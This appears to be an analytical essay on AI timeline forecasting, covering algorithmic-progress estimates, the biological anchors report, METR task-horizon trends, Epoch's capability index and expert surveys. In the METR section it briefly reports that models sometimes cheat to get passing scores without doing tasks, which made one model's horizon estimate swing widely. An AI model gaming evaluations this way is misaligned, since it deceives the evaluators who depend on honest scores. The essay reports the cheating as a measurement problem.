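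They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an earlier type of network, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage in computation was 7.9-fold at an easy level of performance and 29-fold at a harder one. One would expect this growth if the two types improve at different rates as computation increases. Suppose the LSTM's error falls in proportion to C^−p and the Transformer's in proportion to C^−q, where C is computation and q is larger than p. To match a Transformer that uses computation C, the LSTM needs computation proportional to C^(q/p). The Transformer's advantage is therefore a factor proportional to C^(q/p − 1), which grows with C.

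Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the gain since 2012 is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Replacing LSTMs with Transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing a budget between a larger model and more data, accounts for a factor of 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. The combined gain is equivalent to 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale.

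On this account, much of the apparently steady flow of new ideas is two old ideas yielding larger gains as budgets increase. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. As modern Transformers get larger, their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold. This conflicts with *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), which attributes the gains largely to many incremental changes.

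The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Its largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the results have to hold over several more orders of magnitude of computation. An earlier version of the study, which Epoch AI quotes, implied a more than 20,000-fold gain at a budget about eight times larger. The study also stops in 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length.

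Better data may be as important as either of the two big changes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. The newest data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. With both changes, efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year. That is 15-fold over the six years, a third of the product of the separate gains. The models were tiny by current standards. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, and that newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Most of their datasets are selected from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much filtering can improve that data.

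Ho observes that capabilities improved over the past year with little growth in training computation. This is some evidence that the progress came from better data, which explains it more easily than algorithms that need more computation.

| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image networks at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Equation fitted to 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 3× (1.5–64×) |
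| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability scale and three LLaMA families | 6× (1–50×) |
| MIRI | Least computation for each index score, 2023–2025 | 16–60×, catch-up only |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments with public recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |

Algorithmic progress of 3- to 6-fold a year seems a reasonable working range for the leading developers. The experiments give lower rates, but they leave out post-training and much of the benefit of scale. There is less reason to be confident that this rate would continue if spending slowed.

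### Effective compute and a million-fold gap

Effective compute combines the two kinds of growth. It is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year, so the yearly growth rates multiply as well:

growth in effective compute = growth in training computation × algorithmic gain

Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, combining a 300,000-fold increase in computation with a 25-fold gain in efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute now grows about tenfold a year, which they get by multiplying yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for algorithms, then rounding down. They estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade. Some estimates for leading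 language models are closer to fivefold.

Suppose transformative AI needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest training run. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, reaching that level will take ln(1,000,000)/ln(g) years.

| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance only | 1.49× | 35 years |
| Computation 5×, algorithms 3× | 15× | 5 years |
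| Computation 5×, algorithms 6× | 30× | 4 years |
| Spending flat, algorithms still 3× | 4.5× | 9 years |
| Spending flat, algorithms slow down too | 2.2× | 18 years |

Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 6-fold brings the date forward by only one year. The date depends far more on whether spending keeps growing. If computation per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, fivefold annual growth in computation requires budgets to grow 3.4-fold a year, unless training runs also become longer. A company whose largest run costs $1 billion today would need about $480 billion for one run five years later, or more than 1% of the yearly output of the United States. With 6-fold algorithmic progress, that run would still cost about $140 billion. Investors would fund such a run only if they expected enormous revenue from the model.

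Gundlach and colleagues mention energy, the supply of chips and regulation as limits besides money. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a commentary on an essay by Beren Millidge, predicts slower progress once developers run out of data and have to wait for new chip factories, which it places between 2028 and 2031.

The last row of the table assumes that 88% of the yearly algorithmic gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, depends on the growth of computation and shrinks in step with it. When growth in computation slows from 5 times a year to 1.49, algorithmic progress drops from 3 times a year to about 1.45. The wait after spending levels off would then be about 18 years, compared with 9 if the two growth rates were independent. The 18 years is a rough figure because the 88% describes past algorithms and may not apply to future ones.

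### How the biological anchors report reaches a date

The million-fold gap was an assumption, and a real forecast needs evidence about how much compute is required. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, looked for that evidence in biology. Her 2020 draft report is the best-known attempt to derive a full timeline forecast from effective compute. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, goes through the report's structure. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky called it the most informative forecast he knew of, and applied it to AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

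Cotra began by assuming that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is the computation needed to run a mind. Training a mind takes much more computation, and she considered six biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much.

| Anchor | What sets the training requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP | 5% |
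| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and slow feedback | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems over evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

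The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains.

For the three neural-network anchors the calculation is

training computation = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

Cotra estimated the number of data points from how the data needs of existing networks grow with their size. The middle term is the horizon, the amount of experience a network needs to get feedback on its performance. A network learning to predict the next word gets feedback immediately, but one learning to run a company might have to act for a year to get a single data point, and training it this way would take millions of times more compute.

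Each anchor has its own probability distribution for the requirement R, and Cotra averaged these distributions using the weights. Most of the probability in the combined distribution is spread across the 17 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors.

She then projected what a developer could afford. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of American output. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. For any year t, the forecast is

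F(t) = P(R, after algorithmic progress up to t ≤ computation affordable in t)

Cotra's forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to *Ajeya Cotra*, a wiki page of passages from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra set aside 10% of the probability, so the anchors alone could never have raised the curve above 90%.

### The 2022 revision and the error about algorithms

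In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. New trend data contributed little to the change. She corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, and some AI systems had improved faster than she expected.

Her view of the requirement had changed more. She now set a lower and more specific bar, AI good enough to automate AI research, which could then produce the remaining advances. She also thought it more likely that training with quick feedback would be enough. Adjacent horizon lengths in her model differ by roughly a factor of 1,000 in training compute. At the growth rates in the report, a requirement 1,000 times lower would be met almost eight years sooner, so a partial shift toward short horizons could explain much of the ten-year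 change without any new measurement of chips or algorithms. She also gave more weight to feedback loops, in which useful AI products attract investment and AI tools speed up research.

The error that stands out today is the forecast's assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra knew that Hernandez and Brown had measured a halving time of 16 months, but she assumed two and a half years, partly because researchers improve fastest on whatever they measure, so efficiency on a standard test may overstate efficiency at useful work. Her assumption implies a gain of 1.3 times a year, while later studies of language models found 3 times or more. Ho's review for Epoch AI cites Alexander's judgment that this underestimate may have made the original median more than a decade too late. Ho adds that Cotra's latest estimate is probably in the 2030s.

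The million-fold gap shows that an error of this size is plausible. At the report's own rates for hardware, spending and algorithms, the gap closes in 15 years while spending is growing and in 25 years once it is flat. If only the algorithmic rate changes, to a threefold improvement each year, those times fall to 8 and 10 years. Faster hardware progress shortens them a little more, since price-performance has recently doubled every 1.74 years instead of every 2.5. This correction is based on measurements, though poor ones, whereas the 2022 revision was based mainly on judgment about what transformative AI would need.

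### The dispute over the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a December 2021 essay. He argued that brains and computers work so differently that the amount of computation in a brain puts no useful limit on the amount an AI would need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected the decisive advance to come from undiscovered methods, whose timing can't be predicted from a smooth rate of algorithmic progress. He thought that transformative AI would probably come sooner than Cotra's median forecast.

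In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting a bound. If today's methods would work with enough computation, new discoveries can only reduce the amount required, so an estimate based on today's methods is an upper limit. This is a good answer to the complaint that Cotra ignored future breakthroughs, but a weaker one to someone who doubts that today's methods would produce transformative AI with any affordable amount of computation. That person would consider the 10% that Cotra reserved much too low, and the biological evidence doesn't settle the disagreement.

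Later evidence on algorithms partly supports each side. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, a single change of architecture, from LSTMs to Transformers, accounts for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale. That fits Yudkowsky's picture of rare, large advances. But the Transformer dates from 2017, and developers have made most of the progress since then by training larger Transformers on better data, much as Cotra assumed in her model.

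Alexander instead criticized the debate over the model, writing that people choose its parts and argue about them on intuition, even though the model is explicit. The weights are the clearest example, since nobody has measured whether the medium horizon deserves 30% or 10%. A reader who moves the difference to the short horizon gets an earlier date from the same trends.

Sarma and colleagues report that models of this kind now give central estimates in the 2030s, and they want independent researchers to challenge the main assumptions and compare the projections with what happens. Some of the biological anchors report's inputs can already be checked this way. The report assumed too low a rate of algorithmic progress, and probably too low a rate of hardware progress as well. Its estimate of the computation required for transformative AI is much harder to check, because even the arrival of such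 AI would show only that the computation used was enough, not how much less would have been enough.

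## Graphs of AI capability: METR's task lengths and Epoch's index

Because nobody knows how much computation transformative AI needs, many forecasters prefer to measure what AI systems can do and extend that trend. The best-known graph of such a trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. It plots each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model can complete it at a stated success rate. The AI Futures Project, a group that builds full timeline forecasts partly on this trend, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes and rejects that assessment, arguing that the graph gives almost no information about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

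### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. The average is a geometric mean, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the graph. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

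Each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%, and it equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

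If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and β is 1, its 80% horizon is 4 hours and its 90% horizon is 1.8 hours. It would succeed at 64-hour tasks 20% of the time. The 50% and 80% horizons are close to those of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR put that model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours.

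A model's success rate can differ widely between tasks of similar length, even near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In the last step, METR plots the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a line:

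log₂(h) = a + (release date) / D

D is the doubling time.

### Three doubling times from one graph

According to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the model behind the original ChatGPT could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. Later models can do much longer tasks. The table combines the January 2026 estimates from METR (2026) with the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra (2026) discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and the figure for Mythos Preview in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

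| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

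METR's January data end with Opus 4.5, and the doubling time depends on which models go into the line.

| Models included | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite | Growth per year, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

If horizons had grown at a steady rate, all three windows would give about the same doubling time, but over two years the slowest rate multiplies horizons by 13 and the fastest by nearly 300. The long window includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, which make the trend line less steep. The short window excludes them but uses fewer models, so one unusually good or bad score can change the slope. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the doubling time since 2024.

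The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models make the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of that drop comes from the change in tasks rather than from faster AI progress.

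Part of the speed-up may also come from the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models' horizons passed through most of the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which makes growth in those years look faster than it was.

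One rough check is to measure growth only after the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 5.3 hours. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days. Two models are weak evidence for a rate, but they suggest that growth in 2025 really was faster than the long-run average, though perhaps not as fast as one doubling every 89 days.

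### When the line reaches a month of work

A common target for extrapolation is 167 hours, one month of full-time work. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* is among the analyses that use it, and *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* compares such a task to a new employee's first project. From the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, the distance is

log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings

Counting from the model's release in February 2026, the trend line reaches a work month after 338 days (January 2027) at the fastest of METR's three rates, 498 days (June 2027) at the middle rate and 745 days (February 2028) at the slowest. The starting task length is also uncertain, so the next table repeats the calculation for both ends of its 95% interval.

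| Doubling time | If the start was 66 hours | If it was 12 hours | If it was 5.3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | June 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |
| 131 days | July 2026 | June 2027 | November 2027 |
| 196 days | October 2026 | February 2028 | October 2028 |

The same exercise in 2025 gave the end of 2027 at the recent rate and the end of 2029 at the long-run rate. Models released since then have moved those dates forward by roughly one to two years.

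The 12-hour figure and the three doubling times aren't strictly comparable, because the doubling times date from January and only the 12-hour figure includes a correction METR made in March 2026. An error in how METR fitted the logistic curves had raised recent models' 50% horizons by more than those of earlier models, and correcting it lowered recent values by up to 20% (METR, 2026). A 20% cut to only the latest models' horizons would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by around five days and delay the January 2027 date by two or three weeks, which is small compared with the 13 months between the dates given by the fastest and slowest rates.

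Requiring a higher success rate makes a bigger difference. An 80% horizon of 4 hours would need 5.4 doublings to reach a work month, which would take 16, 23 or 35 months at the three rates. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar speeds, so using the same rates for both is reasonable.

### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

METR can place a model's horizon accurately only if the suite contains tasks that the model fails. Its January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. Only five tasks in the suite take a person 16 hours or more. By February, METR was describing the suite as "nearly saturated" in a progress report (METR, 2026), and it now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, stressed that the measurement for Opus 4.6 is "extremely noisy".

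Models sometimes cheat by getting a passing score without doing the task, so METR's reviewers examine suspicious runs and rescore them. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. On that evidence alone, a forecaster couldn't tell whether the model's time horizon was shorter than Opus 4.6's or longer than a work month.

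The human times are uncertain too. Witkin objects that METR drew them from a very small and biased sample of people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such problems matter by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope, so it shifts a forecast date by a fixed amount. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a doubling time of 131 days. The analysis could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which would change the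 slope.

In a January 2026 note on the graph's limitations, one of the main developers of METR's method wrote that many people overstate the precision of the estimates and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support (METR, 2026). The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the model works alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR times lack background knowledge of each task, like a new hire, so an employee who knew the project would need less time.

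The biggest gap is between METR's tasks and ordinary work. A computer can score every task automatically, the instructions are complete, and the model never has to deal with other people. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it. It found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The work-month date therefore applies only to well-specified software projects at 50% reliability, and a forecaster still has to estimate how long AGI would take after that.

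### Newer measurements and work inside the laboratories

METR released a larger task suite on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

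One explanation is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR's original suite consisted mostly of such tasks. If this explanation is right, the old graph measured AI on the kind of task where it was improving fastest.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at real research tasks. The tasks come from the company's own work and were not designed for a benchmark. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is between METR's doubling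 times of 131 and 196 days.

The same rough fit puts the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. It hardly grew because the curve became flatter as it rose. These numbers are less certain because they require extending the curve well below two hours. But Naam, who used OpenAI's more detailed data and adjusted for ambiguous tasks, also gets 16 minutes. The figure for Google's researchers is about nine minutes.

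Naam calculates that a benchmark-based estimate of the 80% horizon is 33 times OpenAI's figure for real work. Some of this gap comes from the definition of human time, since an expert on familiar work can be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of about three for messiness and other differences. If real work trails the benchmark by a constant factor of 33, it is five doublings behind, or 22 months at one doubling every 131 days. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would lengthen the delay. OpenAI's figures support this argument less at 50% success than at 80%.

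### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's general measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks and so doesn't depend on one suite of software tasks. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues' 2025 study of algorithmic progress, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (C − d)))

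In Epoch's index, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Because many models share some benchmarks, the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. It can also keep tracking progress after a benchmark becomes too easy, if harder ones replace it.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Using data to September 2026, Epoch later estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. On this index, the rate of progress rose in 2024 and has since been roughly steady. This supports the view that the faster recent growth in METR's task lengths is not just a result of which tasks METR used.

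The index is less useful for forecasting dates because its points have no meaning outside the scale. Nobody knows which score would amount to AGI, whereas people can at least picture a month-long project. Naam describes a rule of thumb in which five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, horizons would double every 130 days, almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. This agreement provides only limited support, because the rule comes from models whose horizons METR had already measured.

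Growth may have sped up again at Anthropic. Scores on the company's own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Outsiders can't check that explanation because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

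The acceleration is also hard to see without Anthropic's unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos with no change of rate. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible gain came from catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. One company's index justifies giving more weight to faster growth, but not yet replacing the rate for the whole field.

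### Results that would count as a surprise

A forecaster can decide in advance what would be faster or slower than trend. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the three rates predict these 50% horizons for the best model:

| Doubling time | End of 2026 | Mid-2027 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 156 hours | 640 hours | 2,670 hours |
| 131 days | 68 hours | 178 hours | 470 hours |
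| 196 days | 38 hours | 73 hours | 140 hours |

In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast of this kind, with a median of 24 hours for the end of the year and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had an estimated task length of 12 hours, and by March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has since used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that estimate refers to 50% success, it is far above Cotra's starting point of five hours but close to the slowest row of the table.

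One new measurement shouldn't settle which row is right. Suppose METR reports 156 hours at the end of 2026, and both that figure and the original 12 hours have independent errors as large as those for Opus 4.6. That result would be only about 1.5 times as likely under the 89-day rate as under the 131-day rate, and about 3 times as likely as under the 196-day rate. A forecaster who had thought the 89-day and 131-day rates equally likely would move to 60% for the 89-day rate. The longer tasks in METR's new suite should reduce those errors and make later results more informative.

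A full year of results on one task suite would be better evidence. If the best 50% horizon grew less than 3.6-fold in that year, progress would be slower than the long-run trend, and if it grew more than 17-fold, progress would be faster than the fastest of the three rates. On Epoch's index, a gain of 8 points in a year would mean a return to the pace before 2024, while a gain of 25 or more would suggest that an acceleration like Anthropic's had spread to the field's best models.

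Results on real work deserve more weight than another record on clean tasks. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments reconsider long timelines once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or once AI automates more than half of AI research. A 167-hour benchmark horizon wouldn't meet the first condition if the same models still failed half of the three-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them.

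## AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

A forecaster using a graph of computing power or task length has to guess what level would amount to AGI. A survey avoids that step by asking people for dates. AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the series as the largest and longest-running of its kind. Katja Grace has led all four waves.

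### Who answers, and which questions they see

For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could find contact details for from the previous year's papers at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and in one journal (JMLR). This was about 20,000 people. For the two earlier waves, it invited only authors from NeurIPS and ICML.

Grace describes the procedure in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team paid respondents $50 for about 15 minutes' work and repeatedly reminded people who didn't reply. Before launching each survey, the team had test respondents talk through the questions to learn how they interpreted them.

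AI Impacts has more questions than anyone would answer in 15 minutes, so it shows each respondent a random selection. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of the sample. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, though some critics took the low counts for individual questions to mean that respondents had skipped them. Respondents most often skipped the question of how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher, which 90% of those who saw it answered.

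In the 2023 survey, 1,714 respondents answered a question about when AI will match people at every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), and 774 answered one about when it will match them in every occupation (full automation of labor, or FAOL).

### Four waves of answers

The table gives the dates by which the combined forecast reached 50%, and how far away they were at the time.

| Wave | Respondents | HLMI | Years away | FAOL | Years away |
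|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

For HLMI in the 2022 survey, Portfolio gives 2059 and Grace and colleagues give 2060. The forecast was 37 years, which from mid-2022 is mid-2059, so the two sources may differ only in rounding. For FAOL in the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues now give 2136, two years earlier than the original paper's date. Neither discrepancy affects any conclusion here.

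For the latest wave, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and had 1,580 left after removing those from people it had invited by mistake (Portfolio's figures). AI Impacts calls this wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its 2023 wave had over a thousand more respondents.

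The table leaves out the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress*, which used an easier definition of HLMI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that the 2019 researchers also reworded many other questions, so much of their data isn't directly comparable with the rest.

Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date hardly changed, while the FAOL date moved later by 28 years. Both have since moved earlier, FAOL by 66 years and HLMI by about 18.

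### Every task or every job

In each wave, the researchers expected machines to take decades longer to become able to do every job than to do every task, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. It has narrowed since 2022 but is still three times as long as the expected wait for HLMI.

Adoption shouldn't explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, because both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the questions. Respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the HLMI question. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and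 AI researcher) could be automated, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for that too.

The second difference looks more important. Somebody who has just spent a minute thinking about the hardest job they can name will probably give a later date for all jobs. It is unclear whether the later date is more accurate. Thinking about difficult cases is a standard remedy for overconfidence, but it may also anchor the answer to one unusual occupation. AI Impacts could separate the effects of the two differences by asking a random half of the HLMI group about the same occupations first. If their dates moved toward 2100, question order would explain most of the gap.

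A third way of estimating when AI will reach human level gives some support to the earlier HLMI date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If an area was at zero when a respondent joined it and covered a third of the distance in the next ten years, it would need another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But each projection covers only one area, and AI will not reach human level in all areas until the last one gets there.

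### Asking for a year or for a probability

Question wording affects forecasts even when the event is the same. Half the respondents give years for fixed probabilities, the other half give probabilities for fixed years, and each person uses the same format throughout the survey.

In the raw 2023 answers, respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 20 years from then, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 50%. The median time to a 50% chance was therefore 20 years in one format and 40 in the other.

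That inconsistency amounts to 25 percentage points under the simplest assumption, which is that the event is equally likely to happen in each year that begins without it. A 50% chance after 20 years then implies a 75% chance after 40, because the chance that the event still hasn't happened halves every 20 years. Respondents given the other format put the chance after 40 years at 50%. Perhaps people who see a short, a medium and a long horizon spread their answers over the scale and put the long one near the middle. Random assignment rules out the explanation that the two groups were different kinds of people.

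The effect remains when Grace and colleagues fit curves to the answers. The fixed-probabilities format gives a 50% date of 2040, and the fixed-years format gives 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups. If AI Impacts had used only one format in 2023, the published date would have been 2040 or 2057, and the 17-year difference between those is larger than the 13-year shift that made the survey famous. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the effect isn't peculiar to one sample.

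### From three points to one curve

The gamma curve that Grace and colleagues fit to each respondent's three answers has the formula

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here t is the number of years from the survey, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For each person, a computer searches for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three points. Two adjustable numbers can't usually match three points exactly, so the fitted curve differs slightly from what the person wrote. The forecast for the group is then the average height of the n individual curves at each date:

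F(t) for the group = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Taking the mean of forecasters' probabilities at each date, rather than the median, affects the two ends of the combined curve much more than the middle. Suppose three people put the 50% date 10, 30 and 200 years away, and each thinks the event has the same chance of happening every year if it hasn't happened yet. The median is then always the probability given by the person whose 50% date is 30 years away.

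| Method | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 3.4 years | 31 years | about 350 years |
| Median of the probabilities | 4.6 years | 30 years | 100 years |

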